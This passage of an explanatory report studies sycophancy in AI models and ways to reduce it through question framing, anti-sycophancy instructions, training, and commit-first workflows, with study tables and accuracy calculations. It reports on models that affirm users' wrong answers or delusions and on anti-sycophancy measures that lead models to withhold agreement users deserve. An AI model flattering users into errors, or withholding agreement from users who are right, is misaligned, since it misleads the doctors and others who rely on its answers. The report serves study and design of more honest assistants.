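In some of the paired-prompt tests described earlier, models were far more accurate when the prompt left out a wrong answer. Leaving out a correct opinion can make them less accurate, since Lopez and colleagues found that good clinicians' notes made models more likely to list the right diagnosis. But the user still has that opinion and can weigh it against the model's answer afterwards.

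It is hard to keep every trace of a user's first answer out of what the AI sees. A doctor's summary may omit facts that don't fit the suspected diagnosis, so pasting in the whole record is safer. Earlier messages can also reveal what the user thinks. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models in conversations with simulated users and found that 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply. Starting a new conversation with the assistant's memory of past chats switched off removes the influence of earlier messages.

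### Asking instead of telling

Users can also turn their opinion into a question. For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each question as ten statements that varied in how certain they sounded, whether they affirmed or denied the claim, and whether they began with a phrase like "I believe" or "the user believes". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all 440 prompts, and two models graded the replies for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

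Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while replies to statements scored higher by about a quarter of the scale. Part of this gap comes from the measure itself, because a question states no opinion for the model to agree with. Replies were also more sycophantic the more certain the user sounded.

A second experiment is more informative because the user always began with a statement. The researchers compared several ways of handling that statement. The table gives their estimates on the statistical model's scale, where lower numbers mean less sycophancy.

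| What happened to the user's statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| The model answered it as written | 1.13 |
| The model was also told not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model rewrote it as a question, then answered | 0.16 |
| Another model rewrote it, and the answering model saw only the question | −0.55 |

The last method worked best, probably because the answering model was not given the original statement. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped only slightly, and less than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

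Dubois and colleagues chose debatable topics, so their results don't show whether the replies became more accurate. A question can also give away the user's answer, as "Is this pneumonia?" does by naming the suspected disease. The experiment did not compare questions like this with open ones such as "What are the most likely diagnoses?"

### Telling or training a model to agree less

Developers can instruct an AI not to be sycophantic without asking users to change anything. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on why people choose agreeable chatbots, describes a Georgia Tech simulation in which an instruction not to simply agree reduced delusion-affirming replies by 73.8%.

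But measures that reduce sycophancy can also make models withhold agreement from users who are right. *FIGS* used 390 scenarios in which the model should resist the user and 110 in which it should agree. An instruction to be factual reduced sycophancy in all eight models, but it also made every model withhold deserved agreement more often. About half of these new failures were severe.

An instruction against sycophancy can also make a model less willing to commit to an answer. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) compared replies to users who stated a wrong belief, with and without such an instruction. In some settings, the instruction reduced changes from right to wrong answers by up to 6.5 percentage points. But with reasoning switched off, it also turned about a fifth of the answers that DeepSeek and Doubao had got right despite the user's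 belief into expressions of uncertainty. This was less common with reasoning on. For a user who started with the wrong answer, an uncertain reply is better than false confirmation but less useful than a correction.

An October 2026 paper, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, suggests why this trade-off keeps appearing. The researchers gave models suggestions, half of them right and half wrong, that contradicted the models' initial answers. They attributed each suggestion to either the user or a credible source such as a textbook.

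| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted the credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 21% | 27% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 78% | 98% |

Since half of the suggestions were right, Opus 5 must have accepted at most 54% of the credible source's correct suggestions, and Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the source's wrong ones. Opus 5 is therefore harder to mislead than Sonnet 5, but it also rejects more correct suggestions.

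Instructions against sycophancy had a similar effect within each model. Although the instructions mentioned only the user, models that followed the user less often also followed credible sources less often. The researchers then removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models. This left most other abilities intact but made the models respond less to reliable corrections. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference, which suggests that the models were not agreeing just to please the user.

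Training may be able to separate the two tendencies. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) trained five models with five separate rewards, including rewards for resisting pressure, keeping to the evidence in the prompt and being factually correct. The training reduced sycophancy by up to 17 points on a test in which the prompt suggests an answer, although the models had not been trained on prompts of that kind.

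### Who answers first

In an AI-first workflow, the model's first reply cannot copy the user's answer, but the user sees that reply before forming their own opinion. In an AI-second workflow, the user answers first without help, but the model may copy that answer if the prompt includes it. A third arrangement avoids both problems by having the user and the model each give an answer before either is shown the other's.

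| | Can the model copy the user? | Can the model shape the user's first answer? |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-first** | No | Yes |
| **AI-second, with the user's answer in the prompt** | Yes | No |
| **Separate commitment** | No | No |

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested how people are affected by answering before or after they see an AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with each image. The other eight gave provisional answers, then saw the AI's output and could revise. The AI analysed only the images, so the second group was in effect using separate commitment.

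| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Reported a finding that the AI had flagged** | 71% | 65% |
| **Overall accuracy** | 91% | 90% |
| **Accuracy when the AI was right** | 96% | 94% |
| **Accuracy when the AI was wrong** | 62% | 66% |

The last two rows cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree, because the correct answers are most reliable for those. Seeing the AI's output immediately seems to have raised accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4 points when it was wrong. If these differences are real, showing the output immediately improves overall accuracy whenever the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. But the differences are small, and with so few radiologists they could be due to chance.

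Committing first also made people reluctant to change their minds. The second group revised only 70 of its 10,560 answers. It revised about 5% of the answers the AI disagreed with, and no more than five of the roughly 9,000 that matched the AI's. Most of the matching answers correctly said that a finding was absent, but any mistakes the person and the AI shared almost always went uncorrected.

The second group was also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they found the AI less useful. But giving a provisional answer took no extra time overall, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

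### Comparing two separate answers

People who form a judgment before consulting an assistant can't use an AI-first workflow. They can still use separate commitment by writing down their answer, giving the model only the facts of the case, and then comparing its answer with theirs.

The kidney trial by Bentegeac and colleagues worked much like this, and its doctors were considerably more accurate than those without AI. But the trial had no group in which the model saw the doctors' diagnoses, so it does not show how much of the gain came from keeping the two opinions separate. Everett and colleagues' AI-first physicians did slightly better overall than their AI-second ones, but that comparison did not test having the physician and the AI each commit to an answer separately.

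The comparison can bring sycophancy back. If the doctor disagrees and asks the chatbot to reconsider, it may adopt the doctor's diagnosis, as models often did with insistent simulated patients. The doctor should therefore keep the model's original answer in view and treat any revised answer as a new opinion that their own may have influenced. A change is more credible if the model cites a fact from the case that it had overlooked.

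Separate commitment also cannot make people accept a good correction, and doctors in the kidney trial often rejected one.

### Assistants that argue against the user

A developer can also let the assistant see the user's answer and have it look for reasons to reject that answer. Some methods do this before the assistant replies, so the user may see only its conclusion and not an argument against their view. *SWAY* (2026) tested one such method and found that having a model consider the opposite assumption brought sycophancy close to zero in six models, while telling it not to be sycophantic could backfire.

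Other assistants argue with the user directly. Lee also describes an experiment that Hall and Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. The 438 participants discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or an ordinary one. People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies, while those who talked to the validating one enjoyed it more and were more eager to use it again. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one. Longer replies may reflect more thought, but the problems had no correct answers, so the experiment does not show whether anyone's judgment improved.

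Constant criticism has clear drawbacks when answers can be scored. In the forecasting experiments described earlier, a critical chatbot helped people whose first prediction was wrong but made accurate predictions worse.

A gentler approach is to list alternatives without arguing for any of them. For the doctor who suspects pneumonia, the assistant could also list a blood clot and heart failure, with the findings that would distinguish the three. The doctor would then have something specific to check, even if the assistant agreed that pneumonia was most likely. But an assistant that reads the doctor's opinion before writing the list may leave out the right diagnosis, as GPT-4o often did in Lopez and colleagues' study, so it is safer to have it write the list from the case alone.

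### When constant challenge does more harm than good

Suppose again that 60 of a user's 100 initial answers are right, and that each question has two possible answers. An assistant that always argues for the other answer challenges all 40 wrong answers and all 60 right ones. If the user accepts half of the challenges, whether or not they are justified, 20 wrong answers become right and 30 right answers become wrong. Accuracy falls from 60% to 50%.

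The result depends on how well users can tell justified challenges from unjustified ones. The table compares this assistant with an independent adviser that is right 80% of the time and objects only when its own answer differs from the user's.

| Justified challenges accepted | Unjustified challenges accepted | Accuracy if the assistant always challenges | Accuracy with the independent adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
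| 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 55% | 44% | 56% | 72% |
| 75% | 50% | 60% | 78% |
| 80% | 30% | 74% | 82% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 88% |

The second row uses the rates at which physicians in the skin-lesion study switched their diagnosis when the AI was right and when it was wrong. If users switched at those rates, the assistant that always challenges would lower accuracy by about 4 points.

In general, if a share *p* of initial answers is right, constant challenge improves accuracy only when:

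justified challenges accepted / unjustified challenges accepted > *p* / (1 − *p*)

If an AI challenges every answer, users who are right 60% of the time benefit only if they accept justified challenges more than 1.5 times as often as unjustified ones. For a specialist who is right 95% of the time, the ratio must be above 19, so constant challenge is most dangerous for people who make the fewest mistakes.

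In this example, the assistant that always challenges does better than the independent adviser only if users accept justified challenges more than six times as often as unjustified ones. Users may manage this when a claim is easy to check, such as a calculation, but it is much harder with an ambiguous scan or a forecast. When there are more than two possible answers, a challenge can also move someone from one wrong answer to another, so constant challenges correct fewer mistakes for the same number of right answers lost.

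These figures are based on the assumption that users either switch or keep their answer when challenged. If a challenge prompts them to run a test or look up a fact, it may correct mistakes without leading them to abandon right answers, though it still takes time. An assistant can encourage this by explaining what evidence would show that the user is wrong, and by making clear when it is arguing for a side it does not favour.

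### Taking a second look after the advice

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a system so that people have to think before accepting its advice. For example, the system might ask for the user's own answer first, show advice only on request or make the user wait for it. An experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), found that such designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. But people tended to trust and like a system less if they performed better with it. The designs also helped most among people who enjoy demanding thought, so they may be less helpful to users inclined to accept a reassuring answer.

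These designs aim to reduce automation bias, as did the behavioural nudges in the 2026 randomized trial with 72 physicians mentioned earlier. They may not help when the AI has confirmed a user's mistake, because the user then has no correct answer to fall back on. For example, asking for the user's own answer first does not help if that answer is wrong.

The timing of a prompt to reconsider also matters. A prompt that appears only when the user and the AI disagree misses every false confirmation, while one that appears whenever they agree can catch some but adds many unnecessary checks. In the running example, an adviser that copies the user's answer half the time agrees with 54 right answers and 24 wrong ones. The user would have to recheck all 78, and if rechecking a wrong answer had a one-in-four chance of catching the mistake, would correct only 6.

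Asking the model the question again without showing it the user's answer would narrow the search. The table shows what would happen to those 78 answers in which the model agreed with the user if it gave its own answer the second time.

| | Model still agrees | Model now disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| **User right** | 48 | 6 |
| **User wrong** | 8 | 16 |

The user would then have 22 disputed answers to examine instead of 78, and 16 of those 22 would be mistakes. With this check, the user would find all the sycophantic confirmations in the example but none of the eight coinciding errors. To catch those, the user would need a source with different weaknesses, such as a laboratory test or a colleague who has not heard either opinion.

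Asking "Are you sure?" in the same conversation is a less reliable check. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), a model challenged this way may abandon right answers or correct wrong ones, depending on how much it can write before answering again. If it has room to reason, the challenge can help it correct itself even without new information. But the user's original answer is still in the conversation, so even a well-reasoned second reply is not independent of it.
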